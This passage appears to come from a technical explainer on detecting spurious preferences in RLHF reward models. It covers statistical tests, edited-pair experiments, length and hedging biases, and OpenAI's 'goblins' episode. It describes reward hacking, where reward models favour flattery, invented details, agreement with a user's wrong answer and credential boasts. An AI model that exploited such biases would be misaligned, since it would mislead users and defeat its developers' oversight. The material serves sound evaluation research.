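Later projects automate more of the work. *SAFER* (2025) selects the features that differ most between chosen and rejected responses and has GPT-4o rate how relevant each one is to safety. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) gives each feature an explicit weight in the score. One of its positive features is labeled "Guidance and support", but the texts that activate it include the stock closing line "feel free to let me know!", so someone still has to decide whether the feature responds to helpfulness or to a verbal habit.

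### Patterns that aren't there

A reader who knows which response scored highest will find reasons for it. Hiding the scores prevents this, but chance can still produce patterns.

Suppose a feature appears in only the top response for 12 prompts and in only the random response for 3. If the feature were unrelated to the score, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. That is decent evidence that the feature is related to the score, provided the reader had it in mind before reading the responses. But a reader who checks 20 irrelevant features, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has up to a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the features are independent.

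The notes are therefore a list of features that might be raising the score. Counting the same features again on fresh prompts rules out most of those that appeared by chance. A stronger test is to change only the suspected feature in an output and compare the scores before and after.

### Blind spots shared with the labellers

Hiding the scores doesn't help when the reader makes the same mistakes as the people who labelled the training data. Both may believe a confident answer with invented details, so such an answer can get the top score and still look excellent to the reader.

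Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarisation project in which labellers tended to prefer text copied from the source and approved of summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. For their own project, Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and labellers and researchers then agreed 77% of the time.

Readers of the highest-scoring outputs can avoid being misled by checking claims as well as style. They can open the citations, run the code and redo the arithmetic. For specialised prompts, the reader should be someone who knows the subject.

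Knowing what the labellers rewarded also helps in reading these outputs. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find the features labellers preferred, without choosing those features in advance. If a suspicious feature in the top outputs is also one the labellers preferred, the problem is in the data, and retraining on the same comparisons is unlikely to fix it.

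### Responses the starting policy rarely writes

Reading can find only what the samples contain. Suppose a feature is so highly rewarded that any response with it outscores every response without it. It then appears in the best of 64 responses whenever at least one of the 64 has it. The table shows what this means for rare features:

| Frequency in ordinary responses | Share of best-of-64 outputs with the feature | Chance of meeting it in 60 such outputs |
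|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 32% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.06% | 4% |

Training can still find the features in the last row. A run of 200 steps with 2,048 responses each generates about 410,000 responses, so a feature with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 would appear about four times even if its frequency never rose. If the feature adds 10 points to the score and β is 1, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the feature's odds by e^10, or about 22,000, so it would appear in about 18% of responses.

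One can look for such features in advance by searching directly for high-scoring text instead of sampling it. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for single-token answers in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used ten public reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

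A Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE", while a Llama-based model from the same developer gave its highest to "freedom". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words about violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest mainly to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data.

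On the website EloEverything, people vote on which of two things they rank higher. Out of roughly 7,500 items, the site's users ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The site's users are not a representative sample, but the gap is very large.

Some of these preferences come from the language model on which the reward model was built. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with 54 prompts in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. For positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about love and friendship lower. The same difference appeared in the original Llama and Gemma models before any preference training. An odd preference among the highest-scoring outputs may therefore come from the original language model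 rather than from the preference comparisons.

One-word answers reveal little about how a reward model scores full responses, and there are too many possible longer answers to test them all. Christian and colleagues instead searched for high-scoring longer answers with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens, guided by the reward model's gradients. For the question "What is the worst thing ever?", one search produced a garbled answer that begins "PHD HERE" and ends "This famous response WINS!" A trained policy might never write that, because the KL penalty discourages such unlikely text, but the result is a reason to check ordinary responses for boasts and claimed credentials too.

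*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a policy with a reward for finding responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. The method keeps a response only if the two models' scores for it differ much more than their scores for the starting policy's responses. Someone still has to read the responses it keeps, because the second model may be the one that is wrong.

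### Language models as readers

Language models can read far more outputs than people can. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) give a language model several responses to one prompt, sorted by score, and ask which features are more common among the high-scoring ones. The instructions don't mention reward-model bias, so that the model won't just list well-known biases. Other models then edit responses to add each suspected feature. The search keeps features that raise the score but make the response worse, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model proposes variations on the features that were kept, and the process repeats.

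The researchers tried this with prompts on 20 topics on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. The search produced 17 suspected biases, 10 of which held up on unseen prompts. For example, in answers about made-up events, adding plausible false details raised the score by 2.5 points on average, but the judge preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time.

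The reward model often gave higher scores to text with three spaces between words. The researchers found no triple spacing in ordinary sampled responses, so reading the highest-scoring ones could not have revealed this preference. One response contained a typo, which led the language model to suggest typos as a feature. Later rounds went from typos to doubled words, then to extra spaces.

Without these variations, a language-model reader has the same limitation as a human one. When Wang and colleagues planted artificial biases, the first round of suggestions found them most reliably if only some of the sampled responses had the relevant feature. Each success rate came from only ten attempts, so the exact figures are uncertain. The search found nothing on 13 of the 20 topics, but the reward model may still have biases there.

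*RewardExplainer* (2026) needed only 50 scored pairs to suggest six ways in which responses might exploit another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They include padding, prestigious-sounding language and expressing uncertainty in numbers. Fine-tuning reward models on data built from these suggestions improved the models' results on two tests of bias.

A judge model can also be wrong about what counts as a fault. One of the ten confirmed biases in the Skywork model was toward responses that suggested conspiracy believers see a mental-health professional if the topic was causing them distress. Claude tended to prefer responses without this suggestion, but many people would consider it good advice.

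## How can a suspected spurious preference be confirmed?

A feature that often appears in high-scoring responses may raise their scores, or it may only accompany something else that does. Three tests help to tell which: correlating the feature with the score within each prompt, fitting a regression that includes several features, and editing responses so that only the feature changes. The first two can reuse existing scored responses. Editing takes more work but gives stronger evidence. A confirmed effect isn't necessarily a fault, because people may like the feature too. Checking this requires comparing the reward model's scores with human choices.

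### Correlation within a prompt

This test correlates a feature, such as word count, with the score across many responses to the same prompt, then averages the correlations over prompts. For a feature that is either present or absent, such as an opening compliment, the test compares the mean scores of responses with and without it, using only prompts that have both kinds.

A correlation computed across all prompts can be misleading. If a reward model gives coding answers a high baseline and coding answers tend to be long, length will correlate with the score even if it has no effect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models and found correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.61 across all RewardBench 2 prompts. When they drew 64 responses to each of 512 prompts and computed the correlation within each prompt, its average absolute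 value was 0.10. The two measurements also used different responses, so pooling the prompts may not explain the whole gap. But the within-prompt figure is the relevant one for best-of-n sampling and GRPO, because both compare responses to the same prompt.

If a feature is unrelated to the score, the correlation between them over n responses has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), or 0.126 for 64 responses. Averaging over 60 prompts reduces this to 0.016, so an average correlation of 0.05 would be about three standard errors from zero. The average must use signed correlations, because with 64 responses the absolute value of a single prompt's correlation averages 0.10 by chance alone.

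### Regression with several features

Longer responses often contain more facts, so a correlation with length could really be a correlation with facts. A regression can separate the two if it includes both:

score of response j to prompt i = a_i + b₁ × (feature 1) + b₂ × (feature 2) + … + error

The constant a_i accounts for the prompt's baseline. Each coefficient b estimates how much the score changes when one feature increases by one unit and the other listed features stay the same. With two responses per prompt, this is the same as regressing the margin on the differences in features.

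Suppose, for example, that each relevant fact adds 0.5 points to the score, length itself adds nothing, and responses contain one more fact for every 40 extra words. In a regression of score on length alone, 100 extra words appear to add 0.5 × 100/40 = 1.25 points. Including the number of facts in the regression brings the coefficient on length down to about zero, but this requires someone to think of counting facts.

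Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used this method on Anthropic's HH data, which has 160,800 comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every response for 19 yes-or-no features. The data was meant to train models to prefer two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were traits such as eloquence and positive sentiment. The reward model was a small one from the open-source project OpenAssistant, and its scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. When the other labels were the same, a harmless response scored 2.09 points higher than a harmful one, and an eloquent response scored 0.81 points higher than one that wasn't eloquent.

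In the same regression on an earlier version of the reward model, trained on other data but not on HH, the coefficients were −0.85 for harmlessness and 1.40 for eloquence. The reward for harmlessness therefore came from the HH data, while the reward for eloquence existed before HH was added and then became smaller. Anyone who has reward models from before and after adding a dataset can trace a suspected preference in the same way.

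When two features nearly always occur together, a regression can't separate their effects. This overlap is usually measured with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one feature's variance that the other features predict. Revel and colleagues dropped features with a factor above 5, which corresponds to an R² above 0.8. At a factor of 5, overlap with the other features makes a coefficient's standard error √5, or about 2.2, times as large.

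A regression can also mislead if its labels are inaccurate. Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them. In 73% of the comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo's labels favored neither response on helpfulness or harmlessness. If one response in such a pair was slightly more helpful and also more eloquent, the regression may have attributed the preference for it to eloquence.

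### Edited pairs

The most direct test is to change the feature and see whether the score moves. Suppose 40 of 60 top-scoring responses open with a compliment to the user. We take responses that lack one, add a compliment to each, and score both versions. We also make a third version with a neutral opening sentence of the same length, because any extra sentence might affect the score. The numbers in this table are invented:

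| Prompt | Original | With compliment | With neutral sentence | Compliment minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −1.2 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| Average | 1.57 | 2.13 | 1.70 | 0.43 |

The compliment raises the average score by 0.57 points, but the neutral sentence raises it by 0.13, so only 0.43 points come from the compliment itself. That 0.43 is an average over six pairs, with a standard error of 0.14 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.79. The effect is probably real, but measuring its size properly would take at least 100 pairs.

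With an effect of 0.43 points and a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy would multiply the odds of the complimentary version by about 74.

### Edits that change too much

Making a response longer or friendlier always changes something else too. Language models, which usually write the edits, also tend to make corrections they weren't asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this by testing whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typos to the reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each one to start with a consonant. The rewrite raised one review's score from −7.6 to −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so the 2-point gain can't be attributed to the consonant alone.

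Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite and compare the two rewritten versions. GPT-4o changed the review back so that it started with a vowel again. The typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6, so the comparison gives the correct effect of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the average estimate from the double rewrite stayed near zero, while the estimate from the single rewrite became increasingly wrong.

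The method assumes that the unintended changes are about the same in both directions and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature being tested. The first assumption is less likely to hold when the feature is length, because a rewriter may add information when it lengthens a response and remove some when it shortens one. The only way to find out whether this happened is to read a sample of the edits.

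For several leading reward models of the time, Reber and colleagues found that simply comparing responses with and without a feature gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double-rewrite method did. They suggest that much of the reported "length bias" in reward models may be an artefact of the simple comparison. The double-rewrite method is also fairly inexpensive, as rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

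For formatting, a short program can make the edit instead. Deleting the markers for bold text leaves every word in place.

### Do people like the feature too?

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested formatting with edited pairs. They collected chat responses that had a feature such as bold text, removed it, and scored both versions, with 200 pairs per feature. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the version with the feature won, counting ties as half:

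| Scorer | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 |

With 200 pairs, chance can move a result about 7 points either side of 50%, and most of these results are well outside that range. Scorers also differ a lot in their preferences. FsfairX nearly always gave the version with emojis a lower score, but GPT-4 usually chose it.

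How often people choose the version with the feature is a better benchmark for a reward model than 50%. Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result because the two versions have the same content, but a list can make instructions easier to follow, and readers may reasonably prefer it.

In the invented compliments example, suppose labellers compare the complimentary and neutral versions and choose the complimentary one 40% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a margin of log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. The reward model's average margin is +0.43, so it overvalues the compliment by about 0.84 points. If the labellers had chosen the complimentary version 61% of the time, there would be nothing to correct, since σ(0.43) is 0.61. This calculation requires a calibrated reward model, so an overconfident one needs its scores rescaled first.

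*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. The researchers prepared 100 pairs for each feature with the double-rewrite method. Three people judged every pair, and four reward models trained on Skywork's preference data scored the same pairs.

Human and model preferences largely matched for lists. The tested models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, which would be an extreme bias if measured against 50%, but people usually chose it too. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, and noise in the human votes could account for some of that. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half the pairs, which is worse than chance.

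Reward models' choices should be compared with people's pair by pair, because similar overall rates can hide disagreement on individual pairs. For flattering agreement, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the pairs.

These preferences can come from small imbalances in the training data. In a sample of the Skywork data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. This may only be because better-informed answers use more technical terms, but the reward models learned a much stronger preference for jargon. Zhang and colleagues produced the same effect deliberately by starting with training data that had no lists and adding pairs in which the list version was chosen. These pairs made up 0.7% of the data, and the new reward model scored the list version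 higher 77.5% of the time, up from 51%.

### Length

Length is the hardest feature to judge, because a longer answer often contains more of what the user wants. In about 50,000 comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, Zhang and colleagues found that the preferred responses averaged 192 words and the others 160. Those figures can't show whether people liked the preferred responses for their length or their content.

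*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines the preference for length in reward models trained on three datasets. Within batches of outputs, scores correlated with length at 0.72 on WebGPT (human judgements of answers to general questions), 0.55 on Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and 0.67 on RLCD (dialogues with automatically generated preferences). When the researchers balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length and trained again, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the first reward model had learned little besides length.

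They then trained policies with PPO and grouped the outputs by length in 20-token ranges. If a policy had improved in ways other than length, its outputs should have scored higher than the original model's outputs of the same length. Such improvements made up only 2% of the gain in reward on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The average WebGPT answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. The same grouping works before any training, by comparing best-of-64 outputs with random responses of similar length. If the difference in scores mostly disappears, length was responsible for most of it.

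Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only getting close to a target length. Language-model judges compared the resulting policies with the original model:

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight outputs from the original model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

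On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight outputs barely helped or made results worse, so the judges weren't responding to length alone, though they may have favoured long answers. The researchers suspect that training for length under a KL penalty leads a policy to write more descriptive answers, because padding with repetition would move it too far from the original model.

Fein and colleagues tested for length bias without having to decide how long an answer should be. They used school mathematics problems, which have right and wrong answers. For each problem, they had a concise correct solution, a wrong solution of similar length, and a correct solution that a language model had expanded from about 170 words to 480. The expanded solution's length should not make it score below the wrong one, even if people disagree about whether the longer explanation is better.

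Four of their five reward models were recent and strong. The fifth was an old OpenAssistant model that did about as well as guessing on RewardBench 2. The table also includes results on hedging and user agreement, which came from four sets of questions with known answers:

| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats wrong one | Expanded correct answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Agrees with the user's wrong answer |
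|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Allen AI's Llama-3.1-8B reward model | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |

The old model shows the familiar bias towards longer answers. The four recent models are biased towards shorter ones, and their accuracy fell by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct answer was longer. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers selected to remove the earlier bias. Some of the lower scores for longer answers may be justified, because the small language model that expanded the solutions could have introduced mistakes.

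On RewardBench 2, the pooled correlation between length and score was positive for all five models. Anyone who relied on it would have concluded that the recent models reward length, and might have added a length penalty that made the actual problem worse.

### Hedging, agreement, answer order and style

To test for overconfidence, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A plain correct answer should score highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. The reward models usually gave hedged answers lower scores, whether or not the answers were correct. When the top Skywork model compared two versions of the same wrong answer to a mathematics question, it scored the hedged one higher only 0.7% of the time. A hedged correct answer scored higher than a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. On one of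 the four question sets, however, Allen AI's model usually scored hedged wrong answers higher than plain wrong ones.

The test for agreement changed the prompt instead of the response. The researchers selected questions for which the reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer, then added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward models favored the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The selection matters because a reward model that can't identify the correct answer could reasonably be influenced by the user's suggestion.

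When the user suggested the correct answer instead, the top Skywork model chose it only 89% of the time, even though it had chosen the same answer without the suggestion. A small part of the effect may therefore come from the extra sentence itself rather than from a reward for agreement.

Fein and colleagues also report two biases not previously documented in reward models, one of which is sensitivity to answer order. They moved the correct option among positions A, B, C and D and measured accuracy at each position. For the four recent models, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions ranged from 0.8 to 17 points, with the largest differences on mathematics questions. Because only the order changed, these differences are good evidence of a fault, although it matters mainly for prompts that list options.

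The other is sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. The researchers calculated how likely each of 4,800 responses was under ten language models. They treated a response as closer to one model's style if it was unusually likely under that model compared with the others. The correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 in magnitude, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. This is weaker evidence than the edited tests. The responses varied in quality, so a reward model could show such a correlation just because some language models write better answers.

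### The goblins

ChatGPT's goblins, mentioned earlier, show how hard a spurious preference can be to confirm. OpenAI first investigated in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked the investigators to include those words. Both had become more common, but the numbers didn't seem alarming.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including a "Nerdy" one that came with instructions to be playful. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it.

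The playful instructions explained only part of this. The Nerdy reward also tended to score outputs with creature words higher than others for the same problem in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Some secondary accounts misstate this figure, which is a share of datasets, not of responses or goblin mentions. If the words made no difference, about half the datasets would lean each way. The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2% is 21, with 16 leaning towards creature words, and 16 or more would do so by chance only 1.3% of the time.

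Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit spread. As mentions of the creatures rose with the instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks reused outputs reinforced the habit, because developers train later models partly on text that earlier ones wrote. A search of such data for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

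OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though the personality was never available in that model. OpenAI also added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to limit mentions of goblins.

Developers could have run a within-prompt test, which compares outputs for the same problem, before training. They would have needed to sample responses with the Nerdy instructions, score them with the Nerdy reward, and run the word-frequency comparison described earlier. Samples from ordinary prompts would have missed the problem because the reward didn't apply to them. If only one response in 1,000 mentioned a goblin at first, 3,840 responses would contain about four, so developers would also have needed a larger sample than manual reading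 requires.

Edited pairs could then have shown whether the reward was higher for the creatures specifically or for any playful metaphor. For example, one could replace "a little goblin in the code" with "a little gear loose in the code" and compare the scores.

But a comparison with human preferences might well have failed to show that the preference for goblins was spurious. OpenAI notes that a single goblin in an answer could be charming, so labellers who saw one pair of answers at a time might have preferred the one with the goblin. The habit becomes annoying only when it is repeated, so to detect this kind of problem, labellers would need to judge a series of responses that all contain the feature.

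### Automated search and testing

*RewardExplainer* searches for suspicious features and tests them with edited pairs. A language model reads two responses scored by the reward model and suggests reasons for the difference, such as "repeats the user's details back". For each reason, another language model makes two edits. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the score. To keep each edit small, the program first finds the exact words that show the behaviour.

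A reason passes only if both edits move the score in the expected direction. This also protects against editors that tidy up the text. Correcting typos would raise the score after both edits, so a false reason might pass the first test, where the score should rise, but would tend to fail the second, where it should drop.

The explainer then trains on these results, learning to prefer reasons that passed over reasons that didn't. After training, it can explain new pairs without further edits. On 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, 38–48% of its reasons passed both tests, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o and 19–23% for Contrastive Explanations, an earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. Even the best version's reasons failed more often than they passed, so they still need testing.

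Many of the reasons that pass describe good behaviour. For RM-Mistral-7B, these included answering the question directly and breaking a procedure into steps. Language models filtered the rest and grouped them into the six suspected faults. In the example for numerical uncertainty, the question is about a model whose accuracy should be around 70%, give or take 2 points. The edited answer adds that there is "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate, a figure with no basis in the question.

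Unlike the method Wang and colleagues used on a Skywork reward model, *RewardExplainer* checks whether a behaviour makes responses worse only after the edited-pair tests. Both methods use a language model to decide what counts as a fault, and language models can share the reward model's biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three proprietary models used as judges chose the flattering version of a response about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. People should therefore judge a sample of the edited pairs before anyone changes the reward model.

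## Do these checks predict how good the trained policy will be?

Held-out accuracy predicts fairly well how a reward model will perform in best-of-n sampling. It predicts the results of reinforcement learning less well, and in some experiments hardly at all. Researchers have mostly tested accuracy and other statistics calculated from scores, so there is little evidence on how well reading the highest-scoring outputs predicts the quality of the trained policy.

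### Ten reward models, each serving in turn as the truth

Wen and colleagues ran a controlled test that needed no new human labels. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B on about 105,000 comparisons, swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a different share of the data for each model. They then used each model in turn as a stand-in for true human preference and the other nine as candidates, which gave 90 pairings.

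For each pairing, they measured the candidate's accuracy against the truth on RewardBench's prompts and responses. They also optimised a Llama 3 8B policy against the candidate, using either best-of-n sampling with n = 1,280 or PPO with no KL penalty. The outcome was the ratio of two gains in true score:

(gain from optimising against the candidate) / (gain from optimising against the truth)

A ratio of 0.7 means that the candidate delivered 70% of the improvement that the truth itself would have. The table shows how closely accuracy tracked this ratio:

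| Measure of agreement | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation (compares rank orders) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation (compares values) | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate candidate's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row would be 1 if the most accurate candidate always produced the best policy, and about 0.31 for a random pick. Picking the most accurate reward model helps, but it often misses the one that produces the best policy. Candidates with similar accuracy could also produce policies of quite different quality.

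The PPO figures are too uncertain to justify two decimal places. In a separate analysis of the KL penalty with the same ten reward models, the Spearman correlation without a penalty was 0.48 instead of 0.61. It was 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.10. Wen and colleagues think a moderate penalty makes PPO more stable and so easier to predict, but some of the increase could be due to chance.

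### Which comparisons predict best

Accuracy predicted the outcome slightly better when it was measured on more responses per prompt. With two responses per prompt, its Spearman correlation with the outcome was 0.64 for both best-of-n and PPO. With five responses, which make ten pairs, the correlation was 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of responses, using more responses per prompt usually helped more than using more prompts. With a fixed budget for labelling pairs, this advantage was smaller for best-of-n and not significant for PPO.

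How well the comparisons predicted policy quality depended more on the quality of the responses than on which language model wrote them. For best-of-n, the most predictive comparisons paired a middling chosen response with a poor rejected one. For PPO, they paired a very good chosen response with a middling rejected one. PPO moved the policy further from its starting point, so its results depended more on how the reward model ranked good responses.

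The test prompts should also resemble those the policy will receive. Under best-of-n, results on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with the reward model's accuracy on mathematics, but only 0.29 with its accuracy on ordinary chat. Under PPO, the correlation between mathematics results and accuracy on mathematics was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects results on the others.

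Calibration error barely predicted performance, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. This is unsurprising because changing the scale of the scores affects calibration but not which response best-of-n picks, and the PPO runs had no KL penalty for the scores to be balanced against.

### From accuracy to real improvement

The noise model from the discussion of overoptimisation also gives a rough idea of what a given accuracy is worth. It treats each score as the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed among the policy's responses to a prompt. Let ρ be the correlation between score and truth. Then:

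ρ² = (variance of truth) / (variance of truth + variance of noise)

Wen and colleagues calculate the link between accuracy and ρ² numerically, but there is also a closed form. Take two random responses, and let X be the difference in their true quality and Y the difference in their scores, each divided by its standard deviation. Their correlation is also ρ, so we can write:

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) W

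Here W is a standard normal variable independent of X. If we plot X and W as a point on a plane, every direction from the origin is equally likely. Let α be the angle whose cosine is ρ. Y is then the point's position along an axis tilted by α from the X axis. The reward model ranks the pair wrongly when X and Y have opposite signs, which happens only in two opposite wedges of angle α. Together they cover 2α out of 2π, or arccos(ρ)/π of the circle, so:

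accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

For normal variables, a response that scores s points above average is on average ρ²s points better than average in true quality. The share of a score gain that is real is therefore ρ². Solving for ρ in terms of the accuracy a gives:

ρ = sin(π(a − 1/2)), and the real share is ρ² = cos²(πa)

In best-of-n sampling, the correlation ρ is also the fraction of a perfect scorer's improvement that the reward model achieves. Noise spreads the scores out by a factor of 1/ρ, so the score rises 1/ρ times as much as it would with a perfect scorer. Only a fraction ρ² of that rise is real, which leaves the ratio ρ that Wen and colleagues measured.

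| Accuracy against the truth | Share of the score gain that is real (ρ²) | Share of a perfect scorer's improvement (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 65% | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A reward model with 65% accuracy is therefore more useful than it looks from the second column. Only about a fifth of the gain in score is real, but the chosen responses still improve by almost half as much as they would with a perfect scorer.

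This formula uses accuracy against the true labels, so one should first correct the measured accuracy for label errors, using the formula given earlier. If a reward model matches 72% of held-out labels and a random 15% of those labels are wrong, its true accuracy is 81%, and the real share is about 0.70 instead of the 0.41 calculated from the uncorrected 72%.

The formula also assumes that each pair is two random responses from the policy. Pairs on curated benchmarks are usually easier to tell apart, so a score of 90% on RewardBench doesn't mean that 90% of the gain will be real.

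### Where the formula fails

Wen and colleagues plotted their best-of-n results against the predicted curve, and several pairings were far from it. Scaling could explain part of the gap. They normalised the scores before comparing gains, and if that gave the true and candidate scores the same standard deviation, the model would predict ρ instead of ρ².

However, scale can't explain falling quality. When the reward model trained on unflipped labels was used as the truth, the true score hardly fell as best-of-n selection became stronger. When the truth was instead the reward model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, the true score eventually fell for nearly every candidate, including some about as accurate as candidates in the first case.

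The noise model can't explain this, nor can it explain the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. The relationship between score and truth must have been different among the highest-scoring responses. The formula is therefore best read as an estimate for light optimisation.

### A test with human voters

All these experiments used a reward model in place of human judgement, but Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used real human votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, PPE, is the source of the human-preference scores quoted earlier.

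The researchers selected nine strong public reward models and gave each the same 8,000 prompts, with 16 responses per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each prompt, they paired the reward model's top-scoring response, labeled as chosen, with a response drawn at random from its ranking, labeled as rejected. They then trained nine copies of the Llama model with DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from such pairs without generating new responses during training. Chatbot Arena users compared the trained models blind and cast 12,190 votes.

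The best policy had an Elo rating of 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the original Llama model, which corresponds to beating the original about 55% of the time. Training with five of the nine reward models raised the policy's rating, and training with the other four barely changed it. A reward model's size was a poor predictor of the policy's rating. The policy trained with the largest reward model (340 billion parameters) had the lowest rating of the nine.

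Frick and colleagues then checked which measurements had predicted the ratings:

- Accuracy on 16,038 human comparisons was the best predictor. The paper gives an overall Pearson correlation of 0.77 for its benchmark.
- On questions with checkable answers, the area under the ROC curve had the highest correlations. They rescaled the scores within each prompt first, which reduces the problem of prompt baselines that affects a pooled curve.
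- Results in a reward model's weakest categories usually predicted better than its average. The correlation for accuracy reached 0.80 this way. A likely reason is that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category.
- The order in which a reward model ranked 20 chatbots overall had almost no correlation with the ratings.
- Scores on the original RewardBench had a negative correlation with the ratings.

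Nine reward models are too few for a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95 with a sample that small, and Frick and colleagues picked out the best of many measurements. The test comparisons and the final votes also came from users of the same website, which should give accuracy on those comparisons an advantage as a predictor.

The negative result for RewardBench probably reflects how the reward models were chosen. They were popular models that already scored well on it, and small differences near the top of a benchmark may have little to do with quality.

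### Best-of-n and PPO can disagree

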